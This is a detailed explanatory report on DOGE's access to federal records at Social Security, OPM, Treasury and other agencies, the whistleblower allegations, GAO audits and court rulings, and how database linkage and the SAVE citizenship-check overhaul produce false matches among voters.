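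The team's departure also doesn't show where the data are. The Supreme Court had lifted the restrictions on DOGE's access in June 2025, and Hollander remarked that August that "the horse has left the barn". Hager (2025) reported in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that key team members had by then moved into permanent jobs at the agency, some as its top technology officials. Temporary advisers can thus end up running the systems they came to inspect.

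Hager's account is also relevant to whether the access served modernization. Dozens of insiders and the former acting head, Leland Dudek, said the team had ignored upgrades and reforms the agency urgently needed. Staff said it could have worked on the long waits for disability decisions or the amount of paperwork claimants must provide, but did neither. Instead, it looked for the fraud that Musk and Trump had proclaimed, and officials said it didn't seem to know how. Some of these people may have resented the newcomers, but Dudek's account carries more weight because he ran the agency while DOGE was there and admitted that he had sometimes made things worse.

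In January 2026 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee wrote to the Social Security Administration asking for details of the corrections (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Two Democratic senators were still complaining about the agency's answers in July. *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (Bracken, 2026) reports that they wrote that the agency had yet to determine with certainty what the team had shared through the outside server or in the encrypted file.

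### What whistleblowers allege

Whistleblowers have made more serious claims about Social Security data, but neither the agency nor any published audit has confirmed them. The agency's chief data officer filed the earliest complaint in 2025, alleging that DOGE staff had uploaded a copy of the Numident, the agency's main database, to a cloud server without the required security monitoring, and citing an internal assessment that had warned of "catastrophic impact" if someone compromised the data. This complaint is more credible than an anonymous tip would be, because a chief data officer should know how the agency stores that database.

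*What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a November 2026 newsletter from American Oversight, a watchdog group suing for records on the matter, describes the January court filing as "seemingly" confirming the allegation. That overstates the filing, which includes an admission that staff had shared unidentified data through Cloudflare but no mention of a copy of the Numident in the cloud. The two episodes suggest similar carelessness, but the Numident copy remains an allegation.

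An anonymous complaint that became public in March 2026 concerns a software engineer who worked for DOGE at Social Security before joining a government contractor in October 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in a story from *The Washington Post*, reported that he allegedly told co-workers he had two restricted databases, the Numident and the "Master Death File", at least one of them on a thumb drive. Together they cover more than 500 million living and dead people. According to American Oversight, he also allegedly planned to use the data at his new employer and told a colleague that he expected a presidential pardon if his actions turned out to be illegal.

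The *Post* reviewed this complaint and interviewed the person who made it, but that shows only that the complaint exists and that its author stands by it. A Social Security spokesperson said the agency, the engineer and the company had all "strongly refuted" the claim, according to a news report on Rep. Larson's website. The agency's inspector general opened an inquiry and passed the complaint to GAO, but does not appear to have published a conclusion. A forensic examination of the drive or the contractor's computers could probably settle the matter. Without one, the public has a second-hand account of what the engineer said and a denial from the people involved.

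According to Bracken, a whistleblower complaint from June 2026 alleges that DOGE planned to add 2.7 million people to Social Security's list of deaths to trigger immigration enforcement. A living person wrongly placed on that list could lose income. The senators asked the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, about the complaint and said he had not responded. If the allegation is true, it is the clearest example of planned misuse in any of these cases, because officials would have been entering information they knew to be false. But the complaint alleges only a plan, so it is not evidence that anyone added the names to the list.

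### Agencies that left auditors guessing

GAO's September 2026 review of six more agencies was much less conclusive than its Treasury audit. Four of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported DOGE access to more than 23 systems. The systems handled contracts, grants, staff and finances, and contained personal information. But GAO could not determine whether DOGE team members could view that information or modify data.

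The evidence on safeguards was also patchy:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training. It gave no evidence of training for the rest.
- The Department of Education had told senators in February 2025 that one DOGE employee had access to two internal systems. GAO later counted six people on the team. The department supplied signed security rules for five of them and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth.
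- The Securities and Exchange Commission showed that a background check on one member was under way and that another member had been through one in 2017. It did not confirm that the 2017 check had ended favorably.

The other three agencies provided no information about their safeguards. One of them, the Department of Veterans Affairs, said publicly in February 2025 that DOGE representatives were reviewing its contracts, but it never told GAO which systems they could use. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

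After an 18-month audit, GAO could not tell Congress what DOGE staff had been able to do at any of the six agencies. Missing documents don't prove that safeguards were missing, since an agency may have trained every member of its team and not sent the proof. But even if every team behaved perfectly, it is a problem that neither Congress nor the public can now confirm it.

The National Labor Relations Board is the only agency where GAO reported that DOGE staff had not used their access, at least in the period it checked. Two staff joined the board on loan from the General Services Administration between 16 April and 25 July 2025, and asked for access to all seven of its human resources systems. The board prepared access to two, including the personnel folders. But they never collected their laptops, and GAO found no logins in the records of their main network accounts. The board deleted their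 accounts in the two systems before GAO could inspect them, so the permissions listed for each account come from the board's paperwork and staff.

This finding neither supports nor refutes the best-known allegation about the board. In April 2025 a whistleblower on the board's technology staff told Congress that DOGE team members had arrived in March, unlawfully entered the system that holds its case files, and allowed possible foreign actors to steal data. GAO excluded the period before 16 April from its audit because the board's inspector general was investigating the claim. The audit also covered human resources systems, while the allegation concerns case files.

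### Did DOGE feed the records to AI tools?

The evidence that DOGE put government records into AI tools is thin and comes from the press. In February 2025 *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed people who knew about the work, reported that DOGE staff had run sensitive data from the Department of Education through AI software to look for spending to cut. GAO later reviewed the department but could not establish even what the DOGE team there had been able to view, so its review cannot be used to check the report.

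GAO reported no use of AI tools in its Treasury audit, and Social Security described none in its corrections. But both inquiries were about access and security, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that no one used AI. The Treasury laptop blocked unauthorized software, but that control alone might not stop someone from pasting records into a website. Social Security doesn't know which files were on Cloudflare, so it can't say what anyone did with them.

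Feeding records to an AI tool isn't necessarily improper. If an agency runs the tool on its own approved systems, the records can stay under its control, and the analysis may be no more intrusive than an ordinary database search. If an outside company runs the tool, the user has in effect sent that company a copy of the records. To find out which of these happened, if either did, investigators would need documentation of what DOGE staff uploaded and the terms on which the company held it.

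## Why did courts disagree about DOGE's access?

Unions, retirees and federal workers began suing over DOGE's access within weeks of its creation, and judges soon disagreed about what the law allowed. A Maryland judge restricted DOGE's access to records at OPM, the government's personnel agency, on 24 February 2025. An appeals court lifted the restriction on 7 April, and a New York judge imposed another on 20 June.

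Much of the disagreement was about procedure. The Privacy Act lets individuals claim damages for some violations, but it doesn't let a court order an agency to stop this kind of sharing. Plaintiffs who wanted to end DOGE's access therefore relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. That law has its own conditions, and if the plaintiffs failed to meet one, the government could win without showing that DOGE staff had needed any of the records.

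The four main cases stood as follows in December 2026:

| Agency | Result so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OPM | The judge ruled the access unlawful in October 2026 | The government gave no credible reason for it |
| Treasury | The government won in March 2026 | The judge saw the access as internal sharing, which courts don't normally review |
| Labor, and Health and Human Services | Neither side won in March 2026 | Important facts were still in dispute |
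| Social Security | The Supreme Court allowed access in June 2025, and an appeals court threw out the injunction in April 2026 | The appeals court found too little evidence of irreparable harm |

### Who can sue

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or probably soon will, a requirement called standing. When the injury isn't physical or financial, judges look for a similar wrong that American courts have long recognized. The plaintiffs compared DOGE's access to intrusion upon seclusion, which means prying into someone's private affairs in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The intruder doesn't have to publish or use what they find.

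Government lawyers replied that this wrong involves spying on a particular person. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears cases from Maryland, agreed in 2025, reasoning that the law guards against the unease of "targeted snooping". It threw out the Maryland order that had covered OPM, and in spring 2026 it refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026). The argument has some force, because an engineer who can open tens of millions of files has probably never looked at any given person's, and many people would mind such access less than a neighbor reading their letters.

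Judges in New York and Washington, D.C., disagreed. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the opinion that led to the June injunction, Judge Denise Cote cited an earlier appeals court ruling that a person could commit a wrong just by making a secret recording, even if nobody ever listened to it. By the same logic, an agency injures people when it opens their private records to someone with no right to see them.

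In *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (2026), the case against the labor and health departments, Judge John Bates also compared DOGE's access to a breach of confidence. People had given those departments medical and bank details in confidence, and passing the details to outsiders would breach that confidence. He noted that every court in his circuit that had considered the question had rejected the Fourth Circuit's narrower view of intrusion.

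For large databases, Cote and Bates have the more workable rule. People usually can't find out whether anyone opened their file, so if they had to prove that someone had targeted them, almost nobody could sue.

### Is an access grant a final decision?

The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people sue only over "final agency action", meaning a completed decision that has legal consequences. Without this rule, people could sue over every draft and staffing choice.

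This point decided the Treasury case. In *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* (2026), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly described the access to payment systems as unprecedented but still ruled for the government. She said that a policy of sharing records with outsiders, which the plaintiffs had alleged, would probably count as final agency action, because an agency can't take data back by itself once it has shared them. But the evidence showed that everyone the Treasury had authorized was a Treasury employee. A DOGE employee had emailed payment records to another agency, but had done so without approval, so the incident did not amount to a policy.

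Kollar-Kotelly reasoned that sharing records inside an agency is a routine decision with few direct consequences for individuals, and that reviewing it could draw courts into a vast range of agencies' daily decisions. This is probably the government's best argument in any of these cases, because agencies open and close staff accounts all the time and judges are badly placed to supervise that.

Cote rejected a similar argument from OPM, which called its access grants a series of separate personnel decisions. On the evening of inauguration day, OPM's technical staff received what one of them described as a "911-esque call" to give six people access. The usual paperwork arrived more than a week later. OPM also gave five engineers access as a group, and three of them did not confirm that they had completed security training until weeks afterwards. To Cote, this looked like one decision, made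 outside the normal process, to open the systems to DOGE.

The need-to-know exception covers only an agency's own employees, and the two judges also used different tests for who counted as one. Kollar-Kotelly relied on the Treasury's hiring records. Cote looked at what people did, where they worked and who directed them, and held that nobody can be an employee of several agencies at once for this purpose. One of the OPM engineers was paid by the Social Security Administration. Another was on loan to five other agencies and belonged to the Treasury's DOGE team. Cote thought several of the engineers were probably not OPM employees, in which case the exception could not cover them.

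This difference matters for incremental capture because the same small team could enter many agencies by joining each one's staff. If a hiring form is enough to make someone an insider, each entry will look like an internal matter that courts should leave alone. There can be honest reasons to place a team inside an agency, since people who work there learn its systems. But under the Treasury ruling, people whose records the team sees would have little chance of stopping it in court.

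Bates could not settle the question for the labor and health departments. According to Bloomberg Law, he found real disputes about whether the departments had changed their access policies for DOGE, and whether DOGE had arranged its staff's employment so that the staff weren't really department employees.

In the OPM case and the labor and health case, the plaintiffs also sued DOGE directly for exceeding its legal powers. Cote and Bates both ruled for the government on that claim, which succeeds only when officials violate a clear and specific legal limit and no other remedy is available. So far, only an agency that opened its files has lost a final ruling. In 2025 Cote thought it fair to infer that DOGE had told OPM's acting director to speed up the access, but she directed her order at OPM.

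### Did DOGE staff need the records?

Of these judges, only Cote has given a final answer to this question. Between 20 January and early March 2025, OPM gave 17 DOGE staff and three OPM leaders access to at least 14 systems. Most of the systems held personal records. OPM's personal records include Social Security numbers, bank details and health information. Each of the 20 people received administrative access to at least one system.

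OPM's own emails damaged its case. On 27 January the acting director, Charles Ezell, asked for urgent access for three engineers but wrote that "we don't have immediate plans to change anything". On 6 February the chief information officer, Gregory Hogan, wrote that "we have never needed access" to the two main personnel databases, and asked staff to remove that access. Cote also found that the career database administrators who kept the systems running had lost access around the time DOGE arrived. Hogan had their access restored on 6 February.

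An internal review found that only a handful of the 20 had logged in to any system by 6 March. The government argued that this left little room for anyone to have been harmed. Cote concluded instead that people who never logged in had not needed access. The number of logins also understated what DOGE saw, because career staff had extracted names and email addresses from the personnel databases for a DOGE project. Hogan testified that the intention was to give the engineers permissions they might need later. Cote held that a possible future need doesn't satisfy the Privacy Act, especially when, according to Hogan, OPM could grant urgent access within minutes.

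Cote called modernization "an entirely laudable goal" but found that earlier projects had needed little or no personal data. She relied heavily on David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM who had helped modernize systems at the health and State departments without seeing the personal records in them. His colleagues had tested changes without real data, and a few authorized administrators had handled any request for confidential information. When the U.S. Digital Service, which later became the DOGE Service, improved OPM's hiring platform several years earlier, OPM gave a small team access to names and possibly email addresses.

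The government's explanation also changed. Its lawyers first said that DOGE needed the records to modernize technology. They later said that three people had used the hiring platform to carry out the president's hiring freeze, partly by adding pop-up reminders that it was in force. They also told the court that 10 of the 20 people did not have a principal role in modernizing technology.

The government had some reasonable points. Courts normally presume that officials act properly. A new administration can't know on its first day which systems it will have to change, and an agency would slow down badly if it had to write a legal memo for every new account. Cote agreed that the law requires no such memo. Nesting was the plaintiffs' witness, and his experience doesn't prove that engineers never need real records. They might need them to move data into a new database, for instance. But OPM never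 matched particular people and projects to the records they needed, and the need-to-know exception requires at least that.

The 2025 opinion decided only that the plaintiffs would probably win. In her final ruling of 20 October 2026, Cote held that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's restrictions on disclosure and its requirement that agencies keep records secure. Rogelberg reported that, according to Cote, the government's lawyers "barely defend its legality". By then they were relying mainly on what OPM had done since.

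The labor and health case raises similar doubts about whether modernization explains DOGE's access. Bates noted that Trump issued an order on 26 February 2025 that redirected DOGE from software towards cutting contracts and grants, but excluded direct assistance to individuals. Over the following weeks, the health department gave DOGE staff access to some of its most sensitive systems, including one with Medicare patients' medical notes and another with photographs of migrant children who had arrived without a parent. It is hard to see why anyone would need either system to upgrade software or cancel a contract.

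The government can better explain some of the access by pointing to a third order, issued on 20 March. The order directed agencies to share records to find overpayments and fraud, and it specifically required access to unemployment claims that the Labor Department's inspector general had kept under strict control. The next day, the department gave two DOGE staff access to the system that held those claims. A president can assign employees to look for fraud, but the Privacy Act still requires that they need these particular records to do it. No court has yet decided whether that requirement was met at the labor and health departments.

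### Is the harm irreparable if nobody has misused the data?

A plaintiff who wants a court order before the case ends must usually show irreparable harm, which a later judgment could not undo. Judges who agreed that the plaintiffs could sue still disagreed about whether they had shown such harm. Kollar-Kotelly and Bates found that they had not and refused early orders. Cote granted one because she thought disclosure to the wrong officials was itself irreparable harm. She pointed to a 2019 appeals ruling that Trump and his family faced irreparable harm if Congress obtained their financial records, although the Supreme Court later threw out that ruling on other grounds. She also worried about hackers. A 2015 breach at OPM had exposed background-check data on more than 21 million people.

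The same question reached the Supreme Court in the Social Security case. In April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander issued an injunction that allowed DOGE staff to use anonymized data if they met the agency's training and vetting rules. They could also see individual records if they explained in writing why they needed them. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). In a short unsigned order, the Court listed the factors that courts weigh, such as likely success and irreparable injury, and concluded that the team could have the records "in order for those members to do their work", but it did not explain how it had weighed the factors.

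The government had argued that the lower courts were micromanaging the executive branch and making its work inefficient. This argument reflects a serious concern, since lawsuits can take years and a presidential term lasts only four. If an injunction keeps the president's staff from working until the case ends, a later win in court comes too late to be much use.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, answered in dissent that the government had not shown any concrete harm from waiting. She wrote that its complaints merely described "what it means to be constrained by law". She also cited a former Social Security official who said that fraud reviews there typically begin with anonymized data, with reviewers opening individual files only when something looks suspicious. If that is right, much of DOGE's fraud work could have continued under the injunction. Justice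 Elena Kagan would also have denied the government's request.

The Supreme Court's order was provisional and did not decide whether the access was legal. The plaintiffs lost again on 10 April 2026, when the full Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction. It held that they had not shown likely irreparable harm on the evidence Hollander had when she issued the injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026) quotes the majority sending the case back to her for further proceedings, so whether the access was legal is still undecided.

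The limit to the evidence of April 2025 matters because Social Security did not admit until January 2026, long after the Supreme Court had ruled, that its DOGE team had shared data through an unapproved server. If judges wait for proof of misuse, they depend on the agency to discover and report its own lapses. But without that requirement, a court could halt legitimate work over access that harmed nobody. Hollander's injunction was a sensible compromise because it let the work continue while limiting the potential harm.

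### Do later fixes end the case?

OPM (2025) argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to resolve, because the agency had not appealed the injunction and had ended DOGE staff's access. By July 2026 it was also telling the court that it had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared the data, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

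An agency normally can't end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct after someone sues. It has to show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to happen again. Cote ruled in December 2025 that OPM had not shown this. According to Bloomberg Government, she explained that the dispute was about whether OPM had broken the law "in spite of its procedures". In January 2025, OPM already required security training and limited each user's access, but its leaders ignored those rules. New rules would not help much if leaders could ignore them too, or cancel them once the case was over.

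She reached the same conclusion in October 2026. FedScoop reported that she thought OPM had timed its improvements to match the lawsuit's deadlines. DOGE's temporary organization had ended in July, but the executive order that created it was still in effect, so its end "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance of a repeat. Bates had taken a similar view of the Labor Department, where no DOGE staff remained, because the government still maintained that it had done nothing wrong.

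OPM's improvements may still affect what the court orders it to do. Cote has not decided on a remedy and will ask both sides for their views. EFF (2026), the digital rights group whose lawyers represent the workers, asked the court in April to stop OPM from giving records to staff merely to prepare them for future events. That request follows from Cote's reasoning. EFF also asked the court to bar OPM from using the need-to-know exception for DOGE staff. This is harder to justify, since it would exclude even an engineer who worked only for OPM and needed a particular file. The workers have also asked for the deletion of any data that DOGE staff extracted.

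### Can anyone see DOGE's own records?

Plaintiffs can't prove much about access unless they can find out who had it and why. Rulings on this have been mixed too. In December 2025 Cote refused the union's request for further evidence from the government. But in April 2026 she ordered the government to name 16 DOGE staff whose identities it had kept secret. She found that it had offered only "generalized" references to harassment and not enough evidence of danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026).

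Four days after the Fourth Circuit threw out her injunction in the Social Security case, Hollander allowed the plaintiffs to investigate whether DOGE had defied her earlier orders to stop using the agency's data. In June she refused to withdraw that permission and called one of the government's arguments a red herring, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. The investigation could produce testimony from people who have so far explained themselves only through government lawyers.

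The Supreme Court has been more protective of DOGE. On the day it allowed DOGE access to records at Social Security, it also temporarily halted a lower court's order that DOGE give internal records to a watchdog group, according to CAFE, a legal commentary site. DOGE could therefore see the public's records while keeping its own from the public. In October 2026 the justices agreed to hear a case about whether DOGE can keep withholding its records, but they have not yet decided it. The government has a fair interest in letting a president's advisers speak frankly in private, but that interest is weaker when the advisers also run systems and handle personal files.

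Agencies have their own records of what DOGE did. American Oversight sued the Social Security Administration in November 2026 for failing to release some of these records, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026).

### What a court can still undo

OPM began granting access on 20 January 2025. Judge Cote issued an injunction five months later and her final ruling 21 months later. The earlier Maryland order had restricted the access for only six weeks. OPM removed some permissions on its own, on the day *The Washington Post* reported the access and a few days before the first lawsuits. At Social Security, court restrictions lasted 11 weeks before the Supreme Court suspended them. The DOGE team there has since left, and no court has made a final ruling on whether its access was legal. Early orders can work, though. At the Treasury, a court shut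 the DOGE team out within three weeks of DOGE's creation.

A court that rules this late can forbid an agency to do the same thing again and order known holders of copies to delete them. But it can't make anyone forget what they read or recover files that nobody can find, such as whatever Social Security's DOGE team left on the outside server. Courts can sometimes award money. A proposed class action by federal employees over the sharing of their data was still pending in August 2026, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

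Courts are even less able to reverse what officials have already done with the data. OPM built a mass email system from the names and addresses in its personnel databases, and within days of taking office the administration was using it to contact millions of federal workers. One of the first messages offered them a way to resign. Deleting the address list now would not reinstate the workers who accepted.

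## What changes when government databases are linked?

Governments already hold most of the facts they would need to build a detailed picture of a person, but they keep them in different offices. A tax agency has records of someone's income, a health department has records of their treatments, and an immigration service has the date they arrived. An official who wants the whole picture has to persuade several offices to share their records. Linking the databases removes that obstacle, even if the government collects no new information.

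### How record linkage works

Suppose a pension office wants to compare its recipients with another agency's list of people who have moved abroad. It first needs an identifier that appears in both files. A Social Security number works well because it should belong to only one person. Without such a number, the office has to use names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

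The office then needs a match rule to decide how much agreement is enough to treat two records as the same person. "Maria Garcia-Lopez, born 3 April 1961" and "M. Garcia, born 4 March 1961" might be two women, or one woman whose day and month of birth were swapped. The standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, compares how often a field agrees when two records belong to the same person with how often it agrees when they don't. If birth months agree in 97% of true pairs and in one out of 12 other pairs, agreement is about 12 times as likely in a true pair. For a rare surname, the ratio might be in the thousands. If the fields are independent, the office can multiply these ratios together.

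The combined evidence that two records belong to the same person has to be very strong. Two files with a million people each produce a trillion possible pairs, of which at most a million are true matches. Even if the evidence is a million times more likely for records of the same person than for records of different people, a given pair has only about an even chance of being a match. A stricter rule joins fewer strangers' records by mistake but misses more true matches.

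After matching the records, the office can merge them into one profile per person and search the profiles. It can instead ask the other agency a yes-or-no question about each recipient and keep only the answer.

A merged profile can reveal things that none of its sources reveals alone. One file might show that a man became a citizen last year, another that his wife receives Medicaid, and a third that his brother, who lives at the same address, has overstayed a visa. An official who sees all three knows how to put pressure on him. A query of the linked databases can also produce lists that no single office could make, such as every naturalized citizen in a county who votes and receives public benefits.

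AI reduces the work of linking databases, much of which comes from messy records. Programmers used to write special rules for each pair of databases, and clerks had to read scanned forms and case notes. A language model can extract names and addresses from a note, put them in a standard form, write the matching code and turn a plain English question into a database query. It can also join two people's records by mistake, and the error may go unnoticed if nobody checks the result. But large-scale linkage doesn't require AI. The biggest recent American example, described below, matches records by comparing numbers, names and dates.

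### Why an accurate check can be wrong about most of the people it flags

A false match is a linkage or check that wrongly flags a person. Even a low rate of false matches can cause trouble when a government checks a whole population for something rare. Suppose it checks 150 million people, of whom 0.05% are ineligible. The check catches 95% of the ineligible people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

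| Illustrative group | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 75,000 | 71,250 | 3,750 |
| Eligible | 149,925,000 | 749,625 | 149,175,375 |

The check flags about 821,000 people, and fewer than 9% of them are ineligible. An official who trusted every flag would therefore be wrong more than 91% of the time, even though the check's designers could truthfully call it more than 99% accurate.

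If *p* is the share of people who are ineligible, *s* the share of them the check catches, and *f* the share of eligible people it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on how *f* compares with *p*. If the check wrongly flagged only 0.005% of eligible people, about 90% of its flags would be correct. A government therefore needs to measure *f* before it acts on the flags.

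### From the national data center to the order against silos

Americans have argued about linking federal records since the 1960s. In 1965 a committee of social scientists recommended a national data center that would bring together statistical files from many agencies. Its supporters wanted better research on subjects such as poverty and had no interest in individuals. But joining files about the same people required keeping information that identified them, and critics at congressional hearings in 1966 warned that the center could become a store of dossiers. The government dropped the plan, and the debate helped lead to the Privacy Act of 1974.

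Agencies then began to compare their files directly. In 1977 the federal welfare department started matching welfare rolls against the government payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly. As such programs spread, Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which mainly covers matches involving federal benefits, debts and personnel records. Agencies must sign a written agreement that explains the purpose of a match and what will happen to the records. Before they cut someone's benefits, they generally have to verify the result independently, notify the person and allow time to contest it. These rules are a sensible response to the arithmetic above, because they let an agency search widely but make it check the results before it acts.

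On 20 March 2025, Trump signed *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, the order that later figured in the lawsuit against the labor and health departments. An information silo is a store of data that other offices can't easily use. The order told agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agency full and prompt access to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. It also told them to let these records be shared and combined within and between agencies, and to remove internal rules that hindered this. It sought access to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data held by outside companies.

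The order's stated aim was to find waste and fraud, and keeping databases separate does make both harder to detect in some cases. Separation can also be a legal safeguard, but the order treated it mainly as an obstacle. The Privacy Act and the 1988 law stayed in force, but officials were now expected to share records by default, and a custodian who kept them apart had to justify it.

### How an immigration check became a check on voters

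Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) in 1986 to help agencies check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described how SAVE worked before it was overhauled. The system mainly searched the immigration records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Officials generally looked up one person at a time, using a number DHS had issued. SAVE usually couldn't confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because DHS had no files on them. Shortly before the overhaul, agencies outside the federal government paid $1.50 per query, according to the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group.

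Five days after the silos order, Trump signed an order on elections that directed DHS to help state and local officials verify voters' citizenship and the Social Security Administration to make its records available for this. In April 2025, DHS and DOGE announced an overhaul of SAVE to create a "single, reliable source" on noncitizen status (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS, USCIS, DOGE Overhaul Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements Database*, 2025). The day before the elections order, a DOGE team member had signed the "Voter Data Agreement" with an advocacy group, so the idea of comparing voter rolls with Social Security data was also circulating less formally.

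The new version went live in May. Officials could now search by Social Security number and check many people at once, for free. USCIS (2025), the immigration agency within DHS that runs SAVE, explained that most state and local agencies don't collect DHS's identifying numbers. So the Social Security number became the shared identifier linking voter rolls to federal files. The American Immigration Council says the overhaul also brought criminal records, immigration timelines and addresses into the system.

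A check of a voter roll works as follows:

1. A state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
2. DHS sends these details to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own records.
3. Social Security reports whether the number, name and birth date each match, and whether its records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. It may also send the person's state or country of birth.
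4. DHS gives the state a result. If SAVE can't confirm that someone is a citizen, it may tell the state to contact that person, who may then have to prove it.

The D.C. Circuit noted that when a state submits only part of a Social Security number and there is a match, the Social Security Administration gives DHS the full number for its own records. A state's query about a voter can therefore give DHS new information about that person, even if they were born in the United States and have never dealt with the immigration service.

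The Privacy Act requires agencies to publish a notice when they change a system of records in this way. DHS published its *Notice of a modified system of records* (2025), which covered checking citizens by birth, on 31 October, about five months after the new version went live. By then Texas had run its whole voter roll through SAVE. States had checked at least 67 million registrations by September 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026).

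The overhaul may have weakened another safeguard, the manual review of difficult cases by a USCIS team that can check further records and catch typing errors. The Fair Elections Center, a voting rights group, warned that DHS was halting this review for many queries that used only a Social Security number. The appeals court later described human involvement in some queries, so a manual step remains for at least some of them.

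### How often SAVE was wrong

Texas provides the best evidence. In October 2025, the Texas Secretary of State announced that a check of more than 18 million voters had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens", about one in 6,600. By September 2026, county officials had confirmed that at least 578 of these people, or 21%, were citizens, according to *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), which links to the state's announcement. Knutson writes for Democracy Docket, whose founder, Marc Elias, represented Democratic senators and candidates in the SAVE case, but the figures come from a Republican state administration that supports the system. In Travis County, which includes most of Austin, officials investigated 97 flagged voters and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens.

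SAVE's error rate here was much lower than the 0.5% in the illustration. Even if all 2,724 flags had been wrong, it would have wrongly flagged only 0.015% of the state's voters. The 578 known errors amount to about 0.003%. At that rate, a check of 150 million voters would wrongly flag about 4,800 citizens, compared with 750,000 in the illustration. The 578 is a minimum because it counts only people whom counties had confirmed as citizens, and some of the other 2,146 may also have been citizens. Records in other states may be better or worse.

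Many of the errors come from outdated records rather than bad matching. Social Security may have recorded someone as a noncitizen when it issued a number, and never learned that the person later naturalized. SAVE then finds the right person but returns the old citizenship status. A better match rule wouldn't fix this, and the mistakes fall mostly on naturalized citizens, who have the same right to vote as other citizens.

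Texas also had proof in its own files that some of the people SAVE flagged were citizens. In December 2025, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported that counties had found flagged people who had shown proof of citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licenses, when they registered to vote. By May 2026, the state was checking whether any of the 2,724 people on its list had given the department proof, according to Votebeat (2026), a news organization that covers elections. The state could have checked before sending the list to counties seven months earlier.

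The harm depends on what happens after the system flags a voter. Most people can fix the problem by sending a passport or naturalization certificate, but those who miss the letter may lose their registration. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* (2026) reports that in Texas, one new citizen lost her registration without knowing it, and two others had to prove their citizenship because of errors in SAVE. These are few cases out of 18 million voters. Such cases would matter more if a state removed people automatically, or if officials chose which counties to check most aggressively.

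### The lawsuit over SAVE

The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and several individuals sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block the new system that November because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, but she wrote that she "doubts the lawfulness of the Government's actions", according to Democracy Docket's *Judge ‘Doubts the Lawfulness’ of Trump’s Voter Purge Database*. On 22 June 2026 she ruled for the plaintiffs in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), holding that the overhaul had violated the Privacy Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Social Security Act, which protects the confidentiality of Social Security records. In her view, Congress had acted decades earlier to prevent this kind of centralized database.

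Sooknanan refused in July to suspend her ruling during an appeal. Her *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) noted that DHS had recognized, according to its own records, that the new system did not comply with the Privacy Act. The government argued that it couldn't obey her ruling because a court in Florida had ordered it to honor a settlement with that state over SAVE. According to EPIC, she replied that DHS had created this problem by settling while her case was pending.

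On 4 September the D.C. Circuit also refused to suspend the ruling, by two votes to one. The majority relied mainly on procedural grounds, because the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after it lost, and had then ignored Sooknanan's invitation to ask her to consider them. The majority added that, even setting this aside, the government had not made the strong showing it needed. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented and would have excused the government's lateness, partly because the case concerned "an important federal program mandated by Congress", as Law&Crime reported.

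Three weeks later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's ruling while the appeal continues. The majority accepted that the plaintiffs could probably sue, because one of them, a naturalized citizen in Louisiana, had shown that her Social Security record was out of date and that she would probably have had to prove her citizenship. This was a more tangible injury than the plaintiffs in the DOGE cases could usually show. But the majority thought the claims in this case would probably fail.

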